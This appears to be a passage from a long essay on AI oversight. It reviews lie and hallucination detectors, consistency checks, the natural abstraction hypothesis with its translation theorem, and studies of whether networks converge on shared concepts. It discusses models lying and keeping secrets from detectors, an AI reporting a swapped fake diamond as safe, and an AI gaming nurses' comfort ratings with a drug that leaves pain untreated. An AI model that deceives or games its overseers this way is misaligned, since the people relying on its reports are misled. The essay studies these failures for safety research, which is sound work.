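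On new questions, the detector separated GPT-3.5's lies from its honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. The AUROC was 0.98 when the model lied about only one topic, and 0.76 in role-plays that gave the model a reason to lie, such as selling dogs from an unhealthy breed. When the model went along with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, but it rose to 0.74 when the detector used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of just its answers.

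The detector's score closely followed how likely the model was to lie again. It gave false alarms when a prompt had told the model to lie but the model hadn't yet lied, and it missed lies when the model was told to be truthful from then on. It therefore seems to detect a readiness to keep lying, which a model that hides one particular secret may not have. That fits what Cooney and colleagues later found when they tested a detector of this type on models trained to keep secrets, where it did no better than chance.

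*Semantic entropy* detects guesses. The method has a model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they are spread. If a fraction pᵢ of the answers has meaning i, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model that is asked what the drug sotorasib targets and sometimes names the right form of a protein and sometimes a different form. If six of ten answers named one form and four named the other, the entropy would be 0.97. If all ten answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0, whether they were right or wrong.

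The method's developers deliberately excluded errors that a model repeats because it learned them, and lies told for a reward. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Sebastian Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024). Repeated errors are common. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), in some sets of questions, nearly half of the answers that a model repeats with the same meaning are wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, for about 12% of one small model's false answers, all ten attempts were identical. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are unsure. This could help detect more guesses, but not learned errors or lies.

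### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if the model is far more capable than the person checking it. Andrews and Sarkar's measure also gives a minimum size for the error. For the event that the model gave probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, a trader who splits one unit between the two bets makes a sure profit of 0.1. At least one of the model's probabilities must be off by 0.1 or more, whatever the correct probabilities are. The profit doesn't show which one is off, or whether the model was lying, guessing or mistaken.

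Fluri and colleagues warn that failing to find contradictions doesn't show that there are none, and even perfectly consistent answers can be false. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Anyone who bet against her would almost certainly make money, but no set of bets would guarantee a profit, so her forecasts are perfect by a measure that counts only guaranteed profits.

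## The world divides into the same concepts for every capable learner

Consistent answers help an overseer only if she and the AI mean the same thing by them. If an AI's concept of a diamond includes good fakes, the AI can report that the diamond is safe after a thief has swapped it for a fake, without contradicting itself. Under John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, such mismatches should be rare, because the structure of the world favours certain concepts and people and capable AIs will mostly arrive at the same ones.

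### Three claims

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims.

*Abstractability* means that a small summary of a system usually contains everything about it that matters far away. John Wentworth's standard example, repeated in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so information about individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the quantities that collisions leave unchanged, such as the total energy and the number of molecules, remain useful.

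*Convergence* means that many kinds of mind learn roughly these summaries. *Human-compatibility* means that the summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

The world could be abstractable without every capable mind converging on the same abstractions. The gas has its summary whether or not anyone learns it, and two minds with different interests might learn summaries of different things. Convergence could also hold without human-compatibility. Every capable mind might track energy and volume, while most everyday human concepts depended on where we are or what we want. The stars of Orion look like a group only from our part of the galaxy, and a weed is any plant the gardener doesn't want. If "safe" and "honest" are more like "weed" than like "energy", an AI could share all our concepts from physics and still lack the ones an overseer needs most.

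Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, point out that convergence also requires the shared concepts to be roughly discrete. Instead of tracking a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature, a mind could track their sum and their difference, which contain the same information. If every mind used its own mixtures, an overseer would have trouble recognising any of her concepts in an AI.

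One argument for the hypothesis is that children learn a new word from a handful of examples. A handful can't single out one meaning among all the possible ones, so children must already have a short list of candidates. But children have similar brains, so their success is only weak evidence about other kinds of minds.

### Natural latents

A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, without observing the variable directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent *natural* over several parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

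- **Mediation:** given the latent, the parts are independent, so one part provides no further information about another.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough by itself to recover the latent.

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let b be the probability of heads, and let the two parts be the first 500 tosses and the last 500. The share of heads in either half typically differs from b by about

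√(b(1 − b)/500)

which is never more than 0.022. Either half therefore gives the bias to within about two percentage points, and the bias is approximately redundant.

The bias b also mediates between the two halves, meaning that the first half gives no information about the second to someone who already knows b. Suppose b is 60% and the first half contains 305 heads. An observer who started out thinking every bias equally likely would have expected 250 heads in the second half, and now expects about 305. An observer who knew b all along still expects 300, as she did before seeing the first half.

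A latent can meet one condition and fail the other. The list of the first 500 results is a mediator, since someone who has the list can learn nothing more from the first half. But it isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second half. Whether heads outnumbered tails is usually the same in both halves, so it is approximately redundant. It isn't a mediator, because coins with biases of 60% and 90% both give mostly heads, and even someone who knows that heads outnumbered tails can learn more about which coin it is from the first half.

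The choice of parts also matters. If each part were a single toss, no part would be enough to determine the bias. Any moderately sized chunk of a gas at a steady temperature gives almost the same temperature reading, and the details of well-separated chunks are almost independent given that reading. Temperature is therefore approximately natural over chunks of gas, though not over single molecules.

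### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents who model the same parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Call them the overseer and the AI, and let L be a latent in her model and M whatever latents the AI uses. The theorem assumes that they divide the world into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them:

P(X₁, X₂ | her model) = P(X₁, X₂ | the AI's model)

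It also assumes that each agent's latents fully explain how the parts are connected, which is the mediation condition:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L), and the same for M

Under these assumptions, L is guaranteed to be a function of M, whichever latents the AI uses, if and only if L is also redundant:

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In words, the AI's internal variables are certain to settle the value of the overseer's concept exactly when her concept is a natural latent.

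To prove this, suppose L is natural. Given M, the two parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. But they are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary, so M determines L. For the other direction, the AI can use X₁ itself as its latent, because X₁ trivially mediates. When M = X₁, L is a function of M only if X₁ alone determines L. The same argument applies to X₂.

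A direct translator needs a function of this kind, which maps the AI's variables to the overseer's. Christiano and colleagues could not explain why one should exist. The theorem gives conditions under which such a function is guaranteed to exist.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which they illustrate with two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin. Someone who has seen only the second batch guesses whether heads or tails was more common in the first. If every bias is equally likely, her remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that any latent which fully explains the connection between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch.

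A small average error can hide rare but important errors. If two yes-or-no concepts disagree in 1% of cases, knowing one leaves at most about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other. That 1% could include every case in which a thief has left a fake.

The hardest premise to meet in oversight is that both agents make the same predictions. An overseer wants a more capable AI largely because it predicts things she can't. The theorem still applies if the two disagree about other parts of the world, so she could use it for things she predicts as well as the AI does, such as whether the vault's camera and weight sensor will agree on an ordinary day. But if the AI knows that someone may have doctored the camera, the two no longer expect the same readings, and the guarantee no longer holds. The error bounds allow only for imperfect latents, not for disagreement about predictions.

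### From the theorem to the hypothesis

Chan and colleagues criticized Wentworth's earlier theorems, but much of their critique also applies to the 2025 result. Their most damaging point for oversight is that a translation can exist that no one can compute. The AI's variables might determine whether the diamond is safe only in the way that the number RSA-2048 determines its prime factors, which no one has been able to find. Wentworth agreed with this criticism, and *The Plan* still lists how minds represent natural latents as an unsolved problem.

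Chan and colleagues also object that the definitions depend on how one describes the world. Suppose two particles are either both to the left of a line or both to the right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the side is no longer redundant, although nothing in the world has changed.

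Wentworth replied that physics is local and provides a preferred way to divide things up, since no mind's senses naturally blend distant patches of space. His critics doubted this, because physicists often describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes that the two agents already agree on the parts.

Another objection is now weaker. An earlier result described the information that survives along an endless chain of influences, but most useful concepts don't survive that far. For example, the rotation of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy. The newer theorem has error bounds that apply at finite distances.

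The largest gap is that no theorem shows that learners will form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal reason to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are connected, so a learner with limited capacity should favour it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so it suits a learner that may be missing some of its inputs.

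*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) describes two programs that can flip the pixels on a grid of 36, each black or white. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a black central square with a white rim. If both programs have to be short, the first will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "centre" and "rim". They have the same world, senses and limits, but their different goals lead them to different concepts. The essay attributes shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between minds.

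One reply was that if both programs played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. A defender of the hypothesis also pointed out that it concerns broadly capable agents. Narrow agents may use only some of the natural concepts, but the hypothesis would be false if broadly capable agents with different goals and constraints failed to converge on the same concepts. The hypothesis is therefore testable, although a defender can explain away many failures by calling the learner too narrow.

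*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position in between. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they faced similar pressures, not because every swimming animal must have that shape. If concepts converge for the same reason, an overseer may find her own concepts in today's AIs but no longer find them after developers change the design or the training.

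### Temperature, grue and natural kinds

Some critics argue that even temperature depends on the observer. To define a gas's entropy, physicists count the microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists must first divide the possibilities into cells, a step called *coarse-graining*. The laws of mechanics don't determine the cells, so an observer with other interests or instruments might choose different ones and get different large-scale variables.

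The size of the cells is not a serious problem. Cutting every cell in half doubles the count for every large-scale state, which adds the same constant to the entropy at every energy. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so it stays the same.

The differences an observer can detect matter more. If a gas contains two isotopes, someone who can tell them apart needs an extra variable for how they are mixed. Wentworth has accepted that the best summary depends on what an observer can sense. He expects capable minds to overcome such limits, much as people built cameras to detect infrared light, which they can't see. Chaos also limits how much observers can differ. Even someone who cares about only one molecule can't predict its later position better than the usual summary allows, unless her measurements are extraordinarily precise.

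The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a deeper difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody examines it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined tomorrow will be blue. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but that isn't a reason to reject it, since the definition of "green" would also have to mention one for someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen".

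The translation theorem avoids this problem without solving it. Someone who expects emeralds to be grue predicts blue ones tomorrow, so the theorem, which assumes that both agents make the same predictions, doesn't apply to her. If she expects green emeralds, as everyone else does, and only describes them oddly, anyone who knows when people examined the stones can easily translate her words.

Goodman's own answer was that we should prefer words that have been used successfully in past predictions. On that view, "green" is better than "grue" partly because of how we have used the words. Philosophers who believe in *natural kinds* hold instead that some categories match real divisions in nature. The natural abstraction hypothesis is closer to their view, but it includes artefacts. Chan and colleagues think that "car" is probably as natural as "tree", whereas philosophers disagree about whether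 artefacts can be natural kinds.

An overseer may not need to know whether her categories come from the world or from people, as long as the AI shares them. An AI that learns from human writing could pick up "weed" as well as "tree". But the match would then depend on the training data as well as on the world, and it might not last if the AI goes on learning from other sources.

### Whether "good" is like "tree"

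"Tree" is a good candidate for a natural concept because there are many trees and they resemble one another, so anyone who studies some of them learns about the rest. If only one tree were left in the universe, most of the information in its DNA would be useless for predicting anything elsewhere.

It is less clear what the parts would be for "good" or "what people want". One could take the moral judgments of two large groups of people and look for a latent that either group's judgments reveal and that explains why the groups agree. But people agree because of shared prejudices and mistakes as well as shared insights, so the natural latent might be "what people tend to approve of", when the overseer meant what they would approve of if they were better informed.

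Wentworth distinguishes human values from the things people value, such as trees, cars and other people. He once gave a probability of about 70% that the hypothesis is true and that these things are natural concepts, and later raised it to at least 85%. He is less certain that human values are themselves a natural concept.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AIs to share our concepts for predicting nature and would not be surprised if an AI thought about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on how the thinker's own mind works, including human values. For example, "easy to understand" depends on what takes a person effort, and an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. A commenter on *The Plan* made a similar point about "love" and "humour", and added that how people's values would change with more reflection also seems to depend on how human minds work.

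The opposing argument is that an AI has to predict people, and people use ideas about their own values to explain and plan what they do. An AI that lacked those ideas would find human speech and behaviour harder to predict, even where people fail to live up to the values they profess. This is a good reason to expect an AI to have a model of human values, but a weaker reason to expect that model to apply to unfamiliar choices the way people would want, because predicting past behaviour doesn't require that.

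The researcher known as davidad goes further in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, suggesting that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. Between 2016 and 2023 he had believed that a system could have strategic ability without moral ability, citing the game-playing program AlphaZero. But a model that gives admirable answers to questions people can judge may have grasped only what thoughtful people approve of, which differs from what is good mainly in cases where thoughtful people are wrong.

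### Alignment by default

In *Alignment by Default* (2020), Wentworth describes how shared concepts could make alignment much easier. An AI that learns to predict the world, including the people in it, would form a concept of human values along the way. Developers could then train it on rough examples of what people value. The examples would contain errors, but the AI might still use the concept it already had, because that would be simpler than learning the errors.

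As with the human simulator, though, "what the people rating the examples will approve of" fits the examples better than the concept the developers meant, and an AI would also need it to predict people. Even if the AI has exactly the intended concept, training may attach its goals to a different one.

*The Plan* therefore proposes that researchers first learn enough about abstraction to identify concepts inside an AI reliably. They would then choose a suitable concept and redirect the AI's own search for plans towards it. This requires the AI to contain such a concept and to have a search process that people can redirect.

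Wentworth thinks almost every technical approach to alignment would fail if the hypothesis were completely false. An AI could not even follow instructions faithfully if its internal concepts could not represent what the words mean. In 2024 he gave about a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right to expect AIs to have alien concepts where it matters.

Accurate predictions of human judgments would not show that an AI had learned the concepts behind them. Suppose nurses rate how comfortable their patients are, and an AI learns to predict the ratings from facial movements, heart rates and the wording of medical notes. It might predict them almost perfectly without any internal variable for pain. If the hospital then asks it to keep patients comfortable, it may recommend a drug that relaxes the face and slows the heart but does nothing for the pain. The nurses would give high ratings,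 as the AI predicted, and researchers who searched the network for a concept of pain, so that they could make reducing pain its goal, would not find one.

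## Whether trained networks converge on shared concepts

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks with different designs and training should end up with many of the same concepts. Researchers can test this on existing networks, though usually only indirectly, by giving two networks the same items and comparing how each network arranges them.

### Two ways to compare networks

When a network processes a picture or a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a *representation* of that item. Researchers can compare two networks by looking at how each one relates items to one another, such as whether both produce similar representations for a cat and a lion. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the fifth number in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other.

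*Neighbour overlap* depends only on which items are close together. For each of n items, researchers find its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the fraction that appears in both sets, then average these fractions to get the score. Two unrelated networks score about k/(n − 1).

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the overall geometry. Let X contain one network's representations, with a row for each item and the average of each column subtracted, and let Y contain the other's. Then

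CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or resized copy of the other. If each network has only one number per item, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose three networks each place eight things on a line:

| Network | Positions | Nearest neighbours shared with A | CKA with A |
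|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat 0, lion 1, dog 3, wolf 4, car 20, van 21, boat 23, ship 24 | – | – |
| B | cat 0, lion 1, car 3, van 4, dog 20, wolf 21, boat 23, ship 24 | 8 of 8 | 0.09 |
| C | cat 0, dog 1, lion 3, wolf 4, car 20, boat 21, van 23, ship 24 | 0 of 8 | 0.98 |

B keeps every pair from A together but puts the cat closer to the car than to the dog. C separates animals from vehicles, as A does, but pairs them differently.

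### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". In their main test, vision models processed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia while language models processed the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar. The highest overlap was 0.16, on a scale where unrelated networks would score about 0.01 and identical networks 1. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

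They suggest three causes. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world. There, certain networks learn to make the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose boats appear in 5% of scenes, waves in 10%, and both in 4%. Boats and waves then appear together 8 times as often as they would if they were independent (0.04/0.005), so their similarity is log 8. If every picture corresponds to exactly one description and vice versa, the percentages are the same in pictures and in text, and so are the similarities. But real captions omit most of what a picture shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues give themselves.

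Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a stronger version of the hypothesis for text. They ran two encoders (networks that turn a text into one list of numbers) on two sets of texts with none in common. They then trained a translator to turn each encoder's lists into ones that resembled the other's, to recover the original list when translating back, and to keep the lists of similar texts similar. Finally, they translated the lists of new texts and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates from the other encoder came from the same text. For the kind of text used in training, it did 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the encoders. Training was unstable, so these figures come from the best of several runs.

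This is strong evidence that the encoders arrange ordinary text in similar ways. The match was much weaker on medical records, where the translator found the right record only 1% to 60% of the time between encoders built on different underlying networks. For one pair, accuracy fell from 84% on ordinary text to 1% on medical records, although the average similarity between a translation and its target hardly changed (0.83 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match in direction). The translations still landed in roughly the right region but no longer identified individual records.

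Networks also resemble brains to some extent. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted activity in the higher visual cortex. Huh and colleagues take this as support for convergence, since brains and networks both have to find structure in images and sounds. But they also cite work in which the training data strongly affected how well networks matched brains. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, add that the choice of similarity measure can change which models look most like the brain.

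### Neighbours or overall geometry

Gröger and colleagues' main point is that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. If researchers shuffle the captions so that none belongs to its picture, the average CKA is

√(d₁ × d₂) / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two networks' representations vary. With 1,024 items and 100 dimensions in each network, the score is about 0.10, and with 400 dimensions in each it is about 0.39. Depth adds to the problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks give them more chances to find a high score by luck.

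To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times, took the best match each time, and found a threshold c that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. A raw score s above the threshold becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), and a lower score becomes zero. With a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on overall geometry, and named this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis.

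In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible tree of links and counted the links that both trees contained. This measure, which is global but ignores exact distances, also rose with ability. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, the rise flattened. They concluded that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those things are.

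The evidence for agreement beyond neighbourhoods is weaker than it appears. Shi, Han and colleagues found in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that about 88% of the links shared by a vision model and a language model join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction. Its threshold depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that match. The correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. In one family, changing how the numbers were scaled before comparison reversed the trend for both CKA and neighbour overlap. Each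 family has only a few model sizes, so none of these trends is precise. They consider global convergence an open question.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree in detail even on which items are nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be the only other car, so both models choose it. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make of car. When each item's ten nearest neighbours were compared, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop.

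The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues always compared the nearest 1% of items. The ten nearest of 1,024 items are also about 1%, so the "local" neighbourhoods that still matched after Gröger and colleagues' correction are fairly broad categories. This resembles networks A and C in the example, which agree about animals and vehicles but not about which animals belong together. When Koepke and colleagues ranked recent language models by their scores on reasoning tests, the overlap no longer rose with ability, although the 2024 results had predicted that it would. Agreement between vision and language models is weakest on fine distinctions, such as telling a diamond from a good fake.

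### A shared world, shared data or a shared design

Networks could be alike because they model the same world, because they learn from the same human-made data, or because they have similar designs. The simplest way to test the influence of design is to compare networks before training. Usama and Chang (2026) did this in *Convergence Without Understanding*, as part of a study of 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. Neighbour overlap, a measure that depends much less on a network's size, was also higher before training (0.592 against 0.435).

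They infer that training drives models apart from a common starting point, but similarity scores can fall even while networks acquire shared concepts. An untrained network can respond only to surface features, such as which words appear and in what order, and these are the same for every network that receives the problem. Training may replace this shared response with a less uniform one that depends more on meaning. The result does show that high similarity between two language models is poor evidence that they learned the same concepts. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it removes the shared surface features along with any shared meaning.

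Network design is a less plausible explanation when a vision model's representations of pictures match a language model's representations of their captions. Before training, the two models have hardly any surface features in common, because one receives pixels and the other receives text. Their overlap after training is small, but it probably comes from what they learned.

Usama and Chang also found that models agree mostly in how they process the question. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Some of the drop may have little to do with reasoning, because late layers prepare the next word in each model's own vocabulary.

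Similarity between models also does not consistently rise with their success. CKA was 0.897 on problems that most models failed and 0.830 on those that most solved, but in mathematics it was 0.76 on the failed problems and 0.89 on the solved ones. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on other models, barely better than the 62.9% from always predicting the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of a model's answers, depending on which problems the test included.

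The training method matters too, even when the design and the world are the same. Shi and colleagues trained a simple linear network to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The reconstructing layer can undo any stretching by the compressing layer, so the task does not determine the distances between representations. With plain gradient descent, none of the 500 pairs of runs agreed closely on distances or neighbours, even with unlimited data. When they added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. The experiment shows that networks can learn different geometries from the same world even with unlimited data, although larger image networks followed the theory only partly.

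Networks can also behave alike but differ internally. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues on networks that produce the same output, so that someone who sees only the outputs has no reason to suspect that one has orderly internals and the other disordered ones.

The effect of the world is hardest to separate from the effect of human-made data. According to Usama and Chang, Zeyu Li and colleagues found in 2025 that overlap in data and tasks causes networks to become more similar. This fits either explanation, because overlapping datasets also describe the same part of the world. Even comparing vision models with language models doesn't separate the two effects, because people choose what to photograph and what to mention in a caption. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, longer captions made vision and language models more alike, but the gain levelled off at 100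 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole difference between the models.

A network that learned without human examples is a better test. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so any concepts it shares with people can't have come from human games. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on similar positions. This suggests that the structure of a problem can lead people and machines to compatible concepts. But chess has a small board and fixed rules, and the researchers tested only concepts they could also teach to another network.

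Philosophers have raised other objections to inferring from similar representations that networks capture reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may come from accidental correlations instead of a common reality. Both objections concern what the similarity is evidence of, and neither implies that networks have nothing in common.

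### Concepts without a human counterpart

Wentworth treats convergence and human-compatibility as separate claims, so even if AIs converge on the same concepts, those concepts may not be ours. For example, if every network classified gemstones by a property that people had never noticed, an overseer could compare a hundred networks and find that they agreed completely, but still not know what the property was.

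Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that language models may use distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. This claim is stronger than saying that models have ideas nobody has thought of yet, because people could understand such ideas once someone explained them, as the grandmasters did.

Pierucci and colleagues base part of their argument on counting. Finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but an idealised network whose activity varies continuously has too many possible properties to number, so most of them have no description. Most possible positions of a teacup also have no description, so the argument shows little about the distinctions that a trained network uses. They accept that only experiments can settle this.

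One proposal is to treat finding a distinction in a network and understanding it as separate tasks. Researchers could locate a pattern of activity, change it and measure the effect on the network's behaviour without being able to name what the pattern represents. This would be useful to an overseer but incomplete, because she might learn that an unnamed pattern always precedes a certain kind of plan but not whether she would want that plan.

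One hypothesis is that features shared by separately trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses, while features found in only one network may not. If this is right, agreement between networks is some evidence that they also agree with people, but an overseer would still have to test the particular concepts she relies on.

### Ordinary cases and cases that an AI selects

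Nearly all these comparisons average over ordinary items, such as Wikipedia pictures and exam questions. Like the translation theorem's error bounds, a high average can hide the few cases that matter most, such as plans that replace the diamond with a convincing fake. A powerful AI that searches for the best plan may well choose one of these, because a fake diamond could be easier to keep in place than the real one.

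The medical records are a mild example of the same problem, since the translator's average similarity stayed high even though it stopped identifying the right record. This happened without anyone searching for records that would make it fail. To find out whether shared concepts hold up under optimisation, researchers would have to search for items on which the networks disagree, and ask people about those items too.
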